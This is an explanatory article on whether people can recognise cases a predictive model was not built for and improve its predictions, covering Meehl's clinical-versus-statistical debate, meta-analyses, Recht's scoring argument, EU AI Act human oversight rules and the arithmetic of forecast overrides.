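# Can people recognise unfamiliar cases and correct a model's predictions?

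## What does it mean to say that people catch the cases a model was not built for?

Banks, hospitals, courts and weather services use predictive models, which are rules that turn recorded data about a case into a prediction of its outcome. Often a person, such as a loan officer, doctor or forecaster, can accept the prediction or replace it. One common reason for this arrangement is the belief that a person will notice when a case is unlike those used to build the model, and will then predict better than the model does.

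The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will disregard the 90% figure and put the chance near zero.

This story illustrates most of the subject's terms. The table is the *model*, which can be any fixed rule for prediction, from a points table added up by hand to a neural network. The past Fridays, for which somebody recorded whether the professor went, are the *training data*, the cases with known outcomes that people use to build a model. If he was healthy on all of them, this Friday is an *out-of-distribution case*, because it comes from a different process than the one that produced the data. Changing the 90% is an *override*, whether the new figure is near zero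 or only as low as 70%. The broken leg is *private information*, meaning something relevant to the outcome that the person knows but the model's inputs do not contain.

*The Actuary's Final Word* (Recht, 2025) traces Meehl's book to a 1947 lecture series on the border between two ways of studying people: the idiographic approach, which treats every case as unique, and the nomothetic approach, which treats every case as a statistic. A table of Fridays is nomothetic, and the broken leg is an idiographic objection to it. Meehl did not think the objection settled much, and he wanted exceptions of this kind scored like any other prediction. The example is persuasive because anyone can see a plaster cast and work out how it affects a trip to the cinema without training, but few real cases are that clear.

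### How a new case can differ from the old ones

A model uses inputs *x* to predict an outcome *y*. Its training data reflect how often each *x* occurred, P(*x*), and how likely each outcome was for a given *x*, P(*y* | *x*). A *distribution shift* is a change in either of these between the training data and the cases the model is used on.

Suppose a supermarket wants to predict how long a customer will spend at the till. From a few ordinary weeks of records it works out a rule: 40 seconds for paying, plus 3 seconds per item. For a basket of 20 items the rule gives 100 seconds. In the week before Christmas, people turn up with 90 items. The inputs have shifted, and the training data may not include any baskets that large, but if each item still takes 3 seconds to scan, the predicted 310 seconds is about right. In February the shop installs slower scanners, and each item now takes 5 seconds.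 The baskets are the same as in the original records, so P(*x*) hasn't changed, but P(*y* | *x*) has, and every prediction is too low. A customer with 20 items now needs 140 seconds.

The Christmas prediction was accurate only because the 3-second rule happened to hold at 90 items. Nothing in the training data could show that it would. Cashiers might have slowed down when the belt was full, or customers might have fallen behind with the packing. When the inputs change, nobody has checked how well the model works on them. That is a reason to doubt its predictions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

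It also matters where a new case comes from. Every case a model is used on is new in the trivial sense that it was not in the training data. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates unseen cases in a known population from cases in a population that nobody has modelled. A retail chain makes an ordinary out-of-sample prediction when it forecasts monthly sales for one more branch in a market where it already has many. Forecasting sales for its first shop in a dissimilar country is *out-of-population prediction*, which means using a model from one domain to predict in another for which no outcomes are available.

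The lack of known outcomes matters as much as the unfamiliarity. The chain can test how well it predicts sales for an extra branch by setting aside some existing branches, predicting their sales and counting the errors, but it has no sales from abroad to test its predictions for the first shop there. Epidemiologists had the same problem in early 2020, when they used data from Italy to forecast the spread of Covid-19 in countries with different populations, hospitals and habits.

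Sometimes the old model cannot be run on a new case. Hardy and colleagues imagine an ice-cream franchise whose New England sales model needs ten inputs. Only three exist for the new country, and the model has no input for another fact that would be useful there. An expert then has to pick a New England shop that seems comparable, look at the model's prediction for that shop, and adjust it using what they know about the new location. (The experiment in the paper replaces shops with cities and sales with temperatures.) Once the expert has done this for enough cases, a statistician can fit a new model to the expert's estimates and use it in place of the expert, a technique called *judgmental bootstrapping*.

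Meehl's professor is harder to classify than he first appears. His Friday looks ordinary in the table because the table does not record his broken leg. The training data may well have included a few Fridays when he stayed home ill or injured. Those evenings would then be part of the other 10%, and the broken leg would be a rare case from a familiar population, without any shift. The 90% estimate would be correct as an average over Fridays but badly wrong for this one.

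### Unusual cases and wrong predictions

Being unusual is therefore different from being wrongly predicted. The prediction for the Christmas basket was fine even though the basket was unusual, while the prediction for the very ordinary February basket was off by 40 seconds. An assistant who looks for unusual baskets will question the Christmas prediction and accept the February one.

A 2026 dispute over Pangram, a program that classifies text as written by people or by AI, shows that a model can be accurate on cases people expect to be unfamiliar to it. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (Hullman, 2026) reviews the audits and finds little support for the claim that Pangram misjudges African, Caribbean and non-native English writers. Many people had reached that conclusion after Pangram flagged award-winning short stories by several writers of colour as entirely AI-written.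 The conclusion is easy to reach if one supposes that such texts differ from the program's training data. In one test, however, Pangram falsely flagged none of 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language. Tuhin Chakrabarty also ran 187 books by African authors through the program, 97 of them from Zimbabwe, and it rated only one as even 1% AI. The prize-winning stories remain in dispute. The prize organisations report that their own investigations supported the writers, but they have published none of the evidence.

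Pangram makes some of its mistakes on text that a reader would have little reason to find odd. When the research organisation Epoch AI gave it 297 AI-written passages that came from basic prompts, it detected them all, but when the prompts asked for an imitation of a particular author's style, it missed 30 out of 297, about 10%. It can also fail on strange input. Pangram's chief executive reported that a bounty programme had turned up the company's first false positive on a long text from before 2020, a poem that repeats the same six words four thousand times. Anybody would have picked out the poem as a risky case, but the same instinct picked out the student essays, where Pangram did well, and would probably have passed over the imitations.

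Hullman points out that a developer who sets a detector's false-positive rate can expect it to hold only while the training or calibration data represent the cases that come up in practice. The model's user is in a weak position to judge whether they do, because "out-of-distribution" describes how a case relates to a particular body of data, which the user has usually never seen. A rare disease that a dermatologist sees once in a career may appear in thousands of the model's training photographs. The same dermatologist may see nothing unusual in a picture of a common rash, even though the clinic's new camera renders red in a way that no training photograph does.

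People can also apply what they know about one model to another. A 2023 Stanford study by James Zou and others found AI detectors biased against non-native English writers, using a sample of 91 essays from a language exam. It did not test Pangram, so anyone who learned from it what detectors get wrong learned about other detectors. Hullman also speculates that some people may imagine the program doing what they would do themselves, such as looking for suspicious dashes. People know fairly well what is unusual in their own experience, but they mostly have to guess what is unusual relative to the training data unless somebody tells them.

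### Four claims inside the belief

To say that people catch the cases a model was not built for is to make at least four claims at once:

1. People notice that the case is unlike the training data.
2. They judge, correctly, that the model fails on it.
3. They correct the prediction in the right direction, and not so far that the new error is larger than the old one.
4. They leave the other cases alone.

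A glance at the broken leg settles the first three together, which makes it easy to miss that they are separate. If the professor has a cold instead, his colleagues notice, but they may not know whether a cold keeps him at home, and the table may still be right about him. If he has just retired, everybody notices and has good reason to doubt a table based on his working years, but it is unclear which way to correct the prediction. He has more free evenings now, but he may also have lost the colleagues he used to go with.

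Catching the cases a model was not built for also means leaving its other predictions alone. People tend to forget this part, because stories about a caught exception leave out the Fridays when nothing was wrong. A colleague who was once praised for spotting the broken leg may begin to find reasons to override the model every week, such as a headache, a deadline or rain. Overriding a prediction that should have been left alone is a *false alarm*. When a model is right most of the time, there are many more opportunities for false alarms than for real catches.

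If all four claims hold often enough, person and model together predict better than either does alone, which is called *complementarity*. The belief that people catch the cases a model was not built for implies complementarity. But a study that supports only the claim about noticing, for instance by showing that radiologists can pick out odd scans, does not show whether complementarity occurs.

### The belief as its holders state it

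People who hold this belief rarely state it in four parts. A common version is that good experts know when a case is outside the usual distribution and revise their expectations accordingly. *Dumb statistical models, always making people look bad* (2025), an April post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, is more careful. It discusses why it is often hard to demonstrate the value of human knowledge once a decent statistical model exists. Part of the reason is how researchers measure performance. Developers build a model to keep overall error low across many cases, so a comparison across many cases, on data like the training data, should favour the model. One reader summed up the exceptions by saying that people excel in novel situations, such as when there is little training data, when someone has to envision alternative outcomes, or when the data are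 wrong.

These situations are rather different. Where there is little training data, there may be no good model to correct, so a person's success there is weak evidence about overriding one. Envisioning alternative outcomes is a different task from predicting which of a fixed set will occur. Recognising that the data are wrong is closest to the broken-leg case, because the model takes its inputs as given and a person may have grounds to reject them.

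The same reader gave an example of bad data. In 2021 the bank JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a start-up that helped students apply for financial aid. Its founder, Charlie Javice, said it had more than 4 million users. It had fewer than 300,000, and she allegedly hired a data science professor to generate the rest. The reader thought a data expert could have recognised the fake profiles, knowing how messy real data are and what sort of families would use such a service. The reader may be right, but a professor who knows how messy real data are can also add the mess. The bank discovered the discrepancy only when a marketing campaign produced a high rate of undeliverable emails, so the example shows an outcome exposing false data, not an expert recognising them beforehand.

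The belief that people catch the cases a model was not built for is easy to confuse with the belief that human judgment remains essential to building useful models, which three specialists at the statistical software company JMP discuss in *Five reasons why statistical expertise still matters*. They may well be right, since somebody has to decide what to measure and which cases to collect. But overruling a finished model one case at a time is a different job, and skill at building models is poor evidence of skill at that.

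### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law relies on the belief too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, creditworthiness assessment and the administration of justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and interpret its output correctly. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

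The article covers noticing, under anomalies, and the power to override. It also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily, and calls for overseers to remain aware of it. It has no matching clause about false alarms and does not require anyone to check whether overrides make the results better or worse. A lawyer could fairly reply that the article only obliges companies to make oversight possible and contains no prediction about how well people will do it. Still, oversight can reduce risk as intended only if people with these tools find the errors and do not add too many of their own.

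An extra rule for certain remote biometric identification systems requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it. Lawmakers allowed for exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties are law, but they do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable, introduced by an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Commission does not mark any part of Article 14 as amended. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply will generally come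 under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

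## Why do statistical rules usually beat people on familiar cases?

In direct comparisons, experts have seldom predicted better than statistical rules, though they have often done equally well. Most of these comparisons use ordinary cases, such as prisoners up for parole, first-year students and psychiatric patients. Researchers call a prediction *clinical* if a person makes it by informal judgement, whether or not that person works in a clinic, and *statistical* or *mechanical* if it comes from putting the data through a fixed rule.

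### A century of comparisons

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, giving one point for each favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

When two prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and when they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Sources disagree about how accurate the points score was. Recht, who describes a cutoff of ten favourable facts, gives 86% for successes and 51% for failures. Meehl's 1954 book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives 76% and 69%. The psychiatrists were somewhat better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting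 failure on Meehl's figures, but neither beat it at either task on Recht's. The psychiatrists could also call a man doubtful and make no prediction, while the score covered everybody.

Many similar studies followed. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) summarise a meta-analysis of 136 of them, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a win only when the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. Rules won in 64 studies, people won in eight, and the other 64 were roughly level. The eight had no obvious feature in common, so they gave no reason to expect experts to do better in any particular field. Experience and professional training made little difference. William Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000,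 with almost the same split. According to Recht, a second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), had similar results.

More recent evidence from medicine is more favourable to people. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of prognosis. It looked mainly at discrimination, which is how well a method ranks patients who go on to have the outcome above those who do not, and found doctors and models about equal. Models were better calibrated, meaning that their percentages were closer to how often the outcome occurred, but only four studies compared this. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias.

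| Review | Comparisons | Rule better | About equal | Person better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136, on health and behaviour | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124, on ranking patients by risk | 25% | 47% | 28% |

"Usually beat" is therefore a little too strong. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the rule's favour because rules are generally cheaper, which is reasonable for a hospital manager. But on accuracy alone, the older studies show that rules usually do at least as well as people and often do better, and even that is in some doubt for medical prognosis.

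### People with extra information

In most of the 136 studies, the expert had all the data that went into the rule and more, and the rule never had more data than the expert. So the researchers withholding information that experts would normally see probably doesn't explain why the experts lost.

In a 1943 study by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 University of Minnesota students from two numbers, their high-school rank and a college aptitude score. The university's counsellors also predicted the grades, and they had both numbers, several other test results, an eight-page form that each student had filled in, and an interview. Among the women, the clerk's predictions correlated at 0.70 with actual grades and the counsellors' at 0.69. Among the men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35.

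Sawyer's 1966 review of 45 studies made this point more generally. He distinguished how people collect data (with tests and records, or through interviews and observation) from how they combine them (by judgement or by rule). *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) reproduces his results. In 24 comparisons, people who had both kinds of data and combined them by judgement never did significantly better than the competing method, and did significantly worse in 37%. With tests and records alone, they did worse in 25% of 12 comparisons. Rules that combined both kinds of data did better in 60% of ten comparisons and never did worse.

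This casts some doubt on the belief that people catch what a model misses. The most obvious reason to expect a person to improve on a model is that the person has information the model lacks, and these people did, because they had met the student or the patient. The extra information also seems to have been useful, since the rules that included it had the best record of all. It seems a person can know something useful and still predict no better than a rule that lacks it.

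Sawyer's percentages are rough because they rest on small numbers of comparisons and come from different studies. Holt complained in 1970 that some of the formulas had never been tested on new cases, that the measures of success were poor, and that some of the clinicians hardly deserved to be called clinicians. Pederson tried several of the methods on the same Canadian public service managers and found no significant difference between the methods, but with 54 managers in each of two samples, only a large difference would have shown up.

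Melton's study of 543 students is closer to the situation of someone who can override a model, because some counsellors knew the rule's prediction when they made their own. These counsellors tended to be less accurate than the rule alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. With the table, counsellors who were poor predictors did catch up with the good ones.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that statistical rules beat experts because experts are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors rated features of each biopsy and then its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients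 lived, but a formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival.

Even a simple formula can beat people's judgement. At the University of Oregon, Dawes compared ways of predicting the faculty's later ratings of graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, though that figure was based on only 23 students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

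Such studies may be unfair to experts. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) contrasts these studies with research on simple rules of thumb, which suggests that people often judge very well under natural conditions. The experiments may leave out something that experts rely on at work, or an expert's quick judgement may be about as good as anyone can manage with little time and no calculator. The page does not settle which explanation is right.

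### Recht's derivation

Dawes's explanation is psychological. Recht gives a mathematical argument that applies to any expert, however skilled.

Each of *N* people has recorded data *x* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster makes a prediction *p* for each person, and a scoring function S(*p*, *y*), fixed in advance, gives the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

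Now sort the people into groups with identical recorded data. A forecaster who uses only those data has to give everyone in a group the same prediction, *p*(*x*). Write nₓ for the number of people in a group and qₓ for the share of them whose outcome is 1. The average penalty is then a weighted sum over the groups:

average penalty = Σₓ (nₓ / N) × [ qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0) ]

Each bracket contains the prediction for only one group, so minimising each bracket separately minimises the total. For a given scoring function, the prediction that minimises a bracket depends only on qₓ, the group's outcome rate. The best possible prediction for a person therefore depends only on how often the event happens among people with the same data.

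With the *Brier score*, a common penalty for probability forecasts, S(*p*, *y*) = (*p* − *y*)². The bracket becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the prediction. The first is zero when *p* = *q* and grows with the square of the difference between them, so the best prediction is the group's own rate.

Suppose 100 prisoners come up for parole, and the only recorded fact is whether each has ever held a job. Of the 60 who have, 12 (20%) reoffend. Of the 40 who have not, 24 (60%) reoffend. A forecaster who predicts 20% for everyone in the first group and 60% for everyone in the second has an average penalty of 0.16 on the first group, 0.24 on the second and 0.192 overall. Nobody who uses only the job record can get a lower overall average.

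An interviewer might try to do better by looking more closely at the 60 men who have worked. He gives a 10% risk to the 30 who impress him and a 30% risk to the other 30. If his impressions are unrelated to reoffending, six men in each half reoffend, and his penalty for the group rises from 0.16 to 0.17. If instead three of the men who impressed him and nine of the others reoffend, the penalty falls to 0.15.

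So a perceptive interviewer can beat the rule, but only because he has information that the rule lacks. On Meehl's terms, he should write his impression down so that it becomes part of *x*. A rule that uses this extra input can split the 60 men into two groups, and it also scores 0.15.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- The outcome is one of a small, fixed set. Meehl thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions.
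- The person and the rule have the same recorded data.
- The average over many cases decides who predicted better.
- Future cases are like past ones. The qₓ in the formula are the rates among the very people whose outcomes are at stake, which nobody knows beforehand. A real rule uses past rates as estimates of them.

### Which assumptions an unfamiliar case breaks

An out-of-distribution case breaks the last of these assumptions when the link between data and outcomes has changed. For example, a recession might close the firms that usually hire former prisoners, raising reoffending among men with a work record from 20% to 50%. The rule would still predict 20%, which is 0.3 below the true rate and adds 0.09 to its average Brier penalty. An official who raised the prediction to 40% would add only 0.01, but one who lowered it to 10%, reasoning that men who have worked before will cope best in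 a recession, would add 0.16. Once the rates have changed, the proof gives no reason to prefer either the rule or the officials.

Sometimes no past group matches the recorded data, so there is no past rate to use and anyone making a prediction has to extrapolate from other groups. The professor's broken leg violates a different assumption, that the person and the rule have the same data.

Recht says that if the new people's outcomes are completely unlike past experience, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a basis for predicting them. Clinicians also learn from past cases. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who observed in 1952 that doctors choose treatments based on what they have seen happen before, whether in two or three cases or in twenty. Under Meehl's terms, the statistician must also be told of any sign that the rates are about to change.

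The word "completely" matters in Recht's remark because few new cases are unlike everything a person knows. An official may know something about recessions even if the parole records cover only good years. A statistician could build that knowledge into a new rule, but the rule already in use does not contain it. The remark is a good reply to the idea that people have a general gift for unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that they have no advantage on partly unfamiliar ones.

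Grove and Meehl consider a milder change, in which a clinic borrows a formula from elsewhere. If the formula was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several earlier studies and loses 10% in the move, it is still ahead. The clinic's own staff also trained elsewhere, so their judgement may transfer no better than the formula. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the likely sizes of the formula's lead and loss, and it assumes that the new patients are not extremely different from the old. As a simple check, Grove and Meehl suggest having someone tally the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

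Such checks are needed in familiar places too. Recht notes that populations change faster than people update their rules, and that medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A rule's good result in an old comparison is therefore weak evidence that it still works if nobody has checked it since.

### Meehl's reply to "this one is different"

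Meehl expected clinicians to object that they can tell when a case is not like the ones in the table. He replied by asking "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". He said we should judge the clinician by how often he is right when he says this. If that record is worse than the table's, everyone should ignore him.

Grove and Meehl conclude from existing studies that overrides of the broken-leg kind tend to be wrong. Where the clinician and the rule make the same prediction, they do equally well, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Say they disagree on 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. If the clinician is right in 60 of those, the rule is right in the other 40, and the clinician gets 20 more predictions right overall. But clinicians generally aren't more accurate than the rule in these studies, so they can't generally be right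 in most of their disagreements with it.

This goes too far in two respects. First, about half of the studies were draws, which means that the clinician was right about as often as the rule when they disagreed. Second, as Grove and Meehl themselves point out, many disagreements, perhaps most, don't involve special circumstances and arise because the clinician weighs the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that 90 of 100 disagreements are like that and the clinician is right in 32 of them, while the other ten are real exceptions and he is right in eight. He is right in only 40 overall and loses to the rule, even though he judges the exceptions well, and following the rule in those ten cases would make him less accurate.

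Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they called the question very important. They also accepted that many different facts, each of them rare, may together affect a sizeable share of patients. If research showed that people judge exceptions well, Grove and Meehl would advise following the rule in general and overriding it only in clear-cut cases.

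Meehl's reply is less obviously right for events that happen only once. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers, one with a single live round in six chambers and the other with five. He would be foolish to say that the odds don't matter because he will play only once. The example shows that frequencies can guide a single choice. But the prisoner can count the chambers, and with a new kind of event it is often unclear what to count. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this problem when they discuss Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. The estimate changes with each fact they add, such as his age, his heart valve or his daily five-mile walk, and ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible groups.

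Meehl's reply avoids part of this difficulty by counting the clinician's claims instead of the events. A doctor may say "this one is different" about a patient with a rare infection, a patient who has just lost his wife and a patient who has misread the label on his pills. These cases differ, but if she says it fifty times, someone can check how often she was right. If she has said it only four times and been right three times, we can learn little from her record, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 31% of the time. A good record with ordinary exceptions also cannot show that a person will be right about a first pandemic or a first shop abroad, unless we assume that the future is like the past, which is the assumption in question.

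### Does scoring by averages settle the contest in advance?

Recht calls the contest between clinicians and statistical rules a rigged game. Once both sides agree to be judged by their average score, the best procedure has to be statistical, because the best prediction is the rate at which the outcome occurs in a group. He calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure determines the choice of method. He adds that the contest covers only questions already put into a form a machine can process. A family doctor or a judge may consider benefits that no score measures, and a person affected by a decision cares more about their own outcome than about the average.

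Recht's objection holds for the proof but is weaker against the experiments. The proof shows that nobody can beat the true group rates, but Burgess did not have those rates. He used 21 facts and gave them equal weight, and many later rules used less information than the experts they were compared with. Such rules could have done worse than the experts on average, and Recht lists several ways to build a bad one. Anyone who believes that people *predict better* than a model on unfamiliar cases must also accept counting right and wrong predictions.

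Whether rules or people do better can still depend on the measure. If missing a disease does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy person, a doctor should treat everybody whose risk is above 10%. She will make many more wrong diagnoses than a rule with a cutoff of 50%, but she will do less harm. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and doctors in diagnosis probably come from different cutoffs, so the better method depends on the benefits and harms of treatment. We can still use averages if we include these harms in the scoring function, and Recht's derivation works as before.

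An overall average can also hide how well people correct a model on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, ten of them on unfamiliar cases. It gets 900 of the 990 familiar cases right and all ten unfamiliar ones wrong. A person who reviews its predictions corrects all ten but also changes 15 correct predictions to wrong ones. The total number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 895. The overall score correctly shows that the reviewing did more harm than good, but it doesn't show that the person was right about every unfamiliar case. Measuring that requires someone to mark the unfamiliar cases before the outcomes are known and score them separately.

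## What must be true for a person's corrections to reduce error?

Whether an override reduces error depends on how wrong the model was, in which direction, and how far the person moved the prediction. Over many cases, the result also depends on how often the person changes predictions that were already accurate.

### One prediction

A model predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas tomorrow, and the shop sells 110. Write *e* for the model's error, the actual figure minus the prediction, which here is 10. If the manager moves the prediction by *d*, the remaining error is *e* − *d*. Her move has helped if the remaining error is smaller than the old one, ignoring signs:

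|e − d| < |e|

Squaring both sides and cancelling gives d² < 2ed, which is true only when *d* has the same sign as *e* and is less than twice the size of *e*. If the manager raises the prediction by 15, to 115, the error shrinks from 10 to 5. If she raises it by 25, to 125, the error grows to 15. Lowering the prediction by any amount increases the error.

In *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) grade adjustments to sales forecasts by the ratio *d*/*e*, which they call β. A β of 1 is a perfect correction. A β between 0 and 2 reduces the error, and a β below 0 or above 2 increases it. They call an adjustment a "big loss" if it more than doubles the error, which happens when β is below −1 or above 3. In the umbrella example, that means an adjusted forecast below 90 or above 130.

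A correction in the right direction always reduces the error if it stops short of the true value, but it may not if it overshoots. If the manager is sure that the model's prediction is too low but has no idea by how much, she can therefore make a small correction. When the prediction is 10 points too low, raising it by 5 halves the error and cuts a squared penalty, such as the Brier score, from 100 to 25.

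She may also be unsure of the direction. Suppose the model is off by 10 one way or the other, and she guesses the direction correctly with probability *q*. With a squared penalty, a move of size *d* lowers the average penalty by

2(2q − 1)ed − d²

If she is right three times out of four, only moves smaller than 10 lower the average penalty, and a move of 5 lowers it most. If she is only guessing, every move raises the average penalty, and larger moves raise it more.

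The model's accuracy also matters, because only a small correction can improve a prediction that is already close. If the shop had sold 101 umbrellas, raising the prediction by more than 2 would have increased the error.

Computer programs that adjust forecasts run into the same problems. *JudgeCast* (2026) presents one such program and examines its failures on data from PJM, an American electricity grid operator. In some cases the program moved the forecast in the wrong direction, and in others it made a forecast worse that was already close. In both kinds of failure, similar earlier periods had generally supported the adjustment. A sensible adjustment can therefore make a particular forecast worse, so one bad result is weak evidence that the adjustment was a mistake.

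### Many predictions

To see whether overriding pays in the long run, divide the cases into anomalous ones, which the model was not built for and gets badly wrong, and ordinary ones, which people should leave alone. Five numbers then decide the matter:

- *p*, the share of cases that are anomalous
- *h*, the hit rate, or share of anomalous cases that the person overrides
- *G*, the average reduction in error from each of those overrides
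- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or share of ordinary cases that the person overrides
- *L*, the average increase in error from each false alarm

Overriding reduces total error when

phG > (1 − p)fL

If 5% of 1,000 cases are anomalous and a person catches 60% of the anomalies, the person catches 30. If each catch gains 8 points of accuracy, the total gain is 240 points. If the person also raises false alarms on 10% of the 950 ordinary cases, and each false alarm loses 2 points, the 95 false alarms lose 190 points. The net gain is 50 points, or 0.05 per case. The gain falls to zero at a false-alarm rate of about 12.6%.

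This result is very sensitive to how common the anomalies are. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Anomalous cases | Gain from catches | Loss from false alarms at 10% | Net | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 198 | −150 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 240 | 190 | +50 | 12.6% |
| 20% | 960 | 160 | +800 | 60% |

The same reviewer can greatly reduce error in one office and increase it in another, depending on how common strange cases are. A firm that tries out human review during a chaotic year, when perhaps a fifth of its cases are strange, may therefore keep it into a quiet period, when it adds more error than it removes.

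The condition also gives a pass mark for Meehl's test, which counts how often a person is right when they say "this one is different". Overriding the model reduces error when the share of good overrides exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 2/10, or 20%, in the example. The person passes, because 30 of their 125 overrides, or 24%, were good. Someone can be wrong three times out of four here and still improve on the model, because a good override removes four times as much error as a bad one adds. When a prediction can only be right or wrong, *G* and *L* are equal and the pass mark is 50%.

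The calculation compares the person-model team with the model alone. Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person alone, which is usually the easier requirement to meet when the model is good.

### Five assumptions

This condition rests on five assumptions. Three are already part of the belief that people catch the cases a model was not built for. They are that people detect the anomalies, adjust by roughly the right amount and leave the model's other predictions alone. The other two are that anomalies are common or serious enough to matter, and that the person knows something relevant about the new case.

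If anomalies are rare and missing them adds little error, even a skilled reviewer increases total error, as the table's first row shows. Rare anomalies can still justify a reviewer if missing them causes large errors. If 1% of cases are anomalies, each catch would have to reduce error by more than 33 points instead of 8. That may be realistic for a flood forecast, where missing an extreme storm does far more harm than a few needless warnings, but it's less likely for umbrella sales.

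If the person can't detect anomalies well, the losses from false alarms outweigh the gains from catching anomalies. With 5% anomalies and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the person has to catch at least 47.5% of the anomalies to break even. Telling the person to look harder may not help. If a stricter instruction raises the hit rate from 60% to 80% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 20%, the gain rises to 320 points and the loss to 380. When a fifth of cases are anomalous, knowing what to do about an anomaly is more important than spotting it, because someone who overrides cases at random breaks even as long as they still gain 8 points for each anomaly they happen to pick.

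A person can spot an anomaly without knowing which way to move the prediction. Suppose the reviewer catches the same 30 anomalies but moves ten of the predictions the wrong way, losing 8 points on each. The total gain drops from 240 points to 80, which is less than the 190 lost to false alarms, so the reviewer's corrections now do more harm than good.

Even relevant information may be too weak to act on. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied a large industrial company whose salespeople forecast demand using contracts, preliminary orders and customers' inquiries. These sources are less reliable than they sound, since a contract there sets only the maximum a customer may receive. The paper's probability calculations show that seemingly valuable information sometimes cannot improve a forecast.

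Corrections based on real evidence can still increase error. In an invented example, a customer orders a full truckload in 80 weeks out of 100 and nothing in the other 20. A salesperson hears a rumour, before ten of the 20 empty weeks and 16 of the 80 ordinary ones, that the customer is trying another supplier. The rumour is real evidence because it is two and a half times as common before an empty week. But the customer still orders in 16 of the 26 weeks with a rumour. If the salesperson must predict either a full truck or none, and replaces the model's prediction of a full truck with none at every rumour, they will be right ten times and wrong 16 times. The rumour becomes useful only if the salesperson can predict an amount in between, or if sending an empty truck costs more than missing an order.

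People sometimes have useful information that a model lacks. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk. The advisers held 5,269 meetings with students, and their notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that were not in the software's data. The researchers estimate that the advisers plausibly used such knowledge to target about two-thirds of their interventions. That estimate relies on a statistical test of a condition that is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. The advisers were also choosing how to help students, which is different from correcting a predicted grade.

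A person who knows the right direction can still overshoot, and in the umbrella example a small move in the right direction was the safest. But OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, says that large adjustments tend to be the most accurate and small ones tend to hurt, and it advises people to adjust only when they have important information that the model lacks. This is probably because people make large adjustments when they know something, such as that a factory will close, and small ones when they just feel that a figure looks low. Adjusting on a vague feeling is close to guessing the direction, and a guess raises the average penalty however small the adjustment is.

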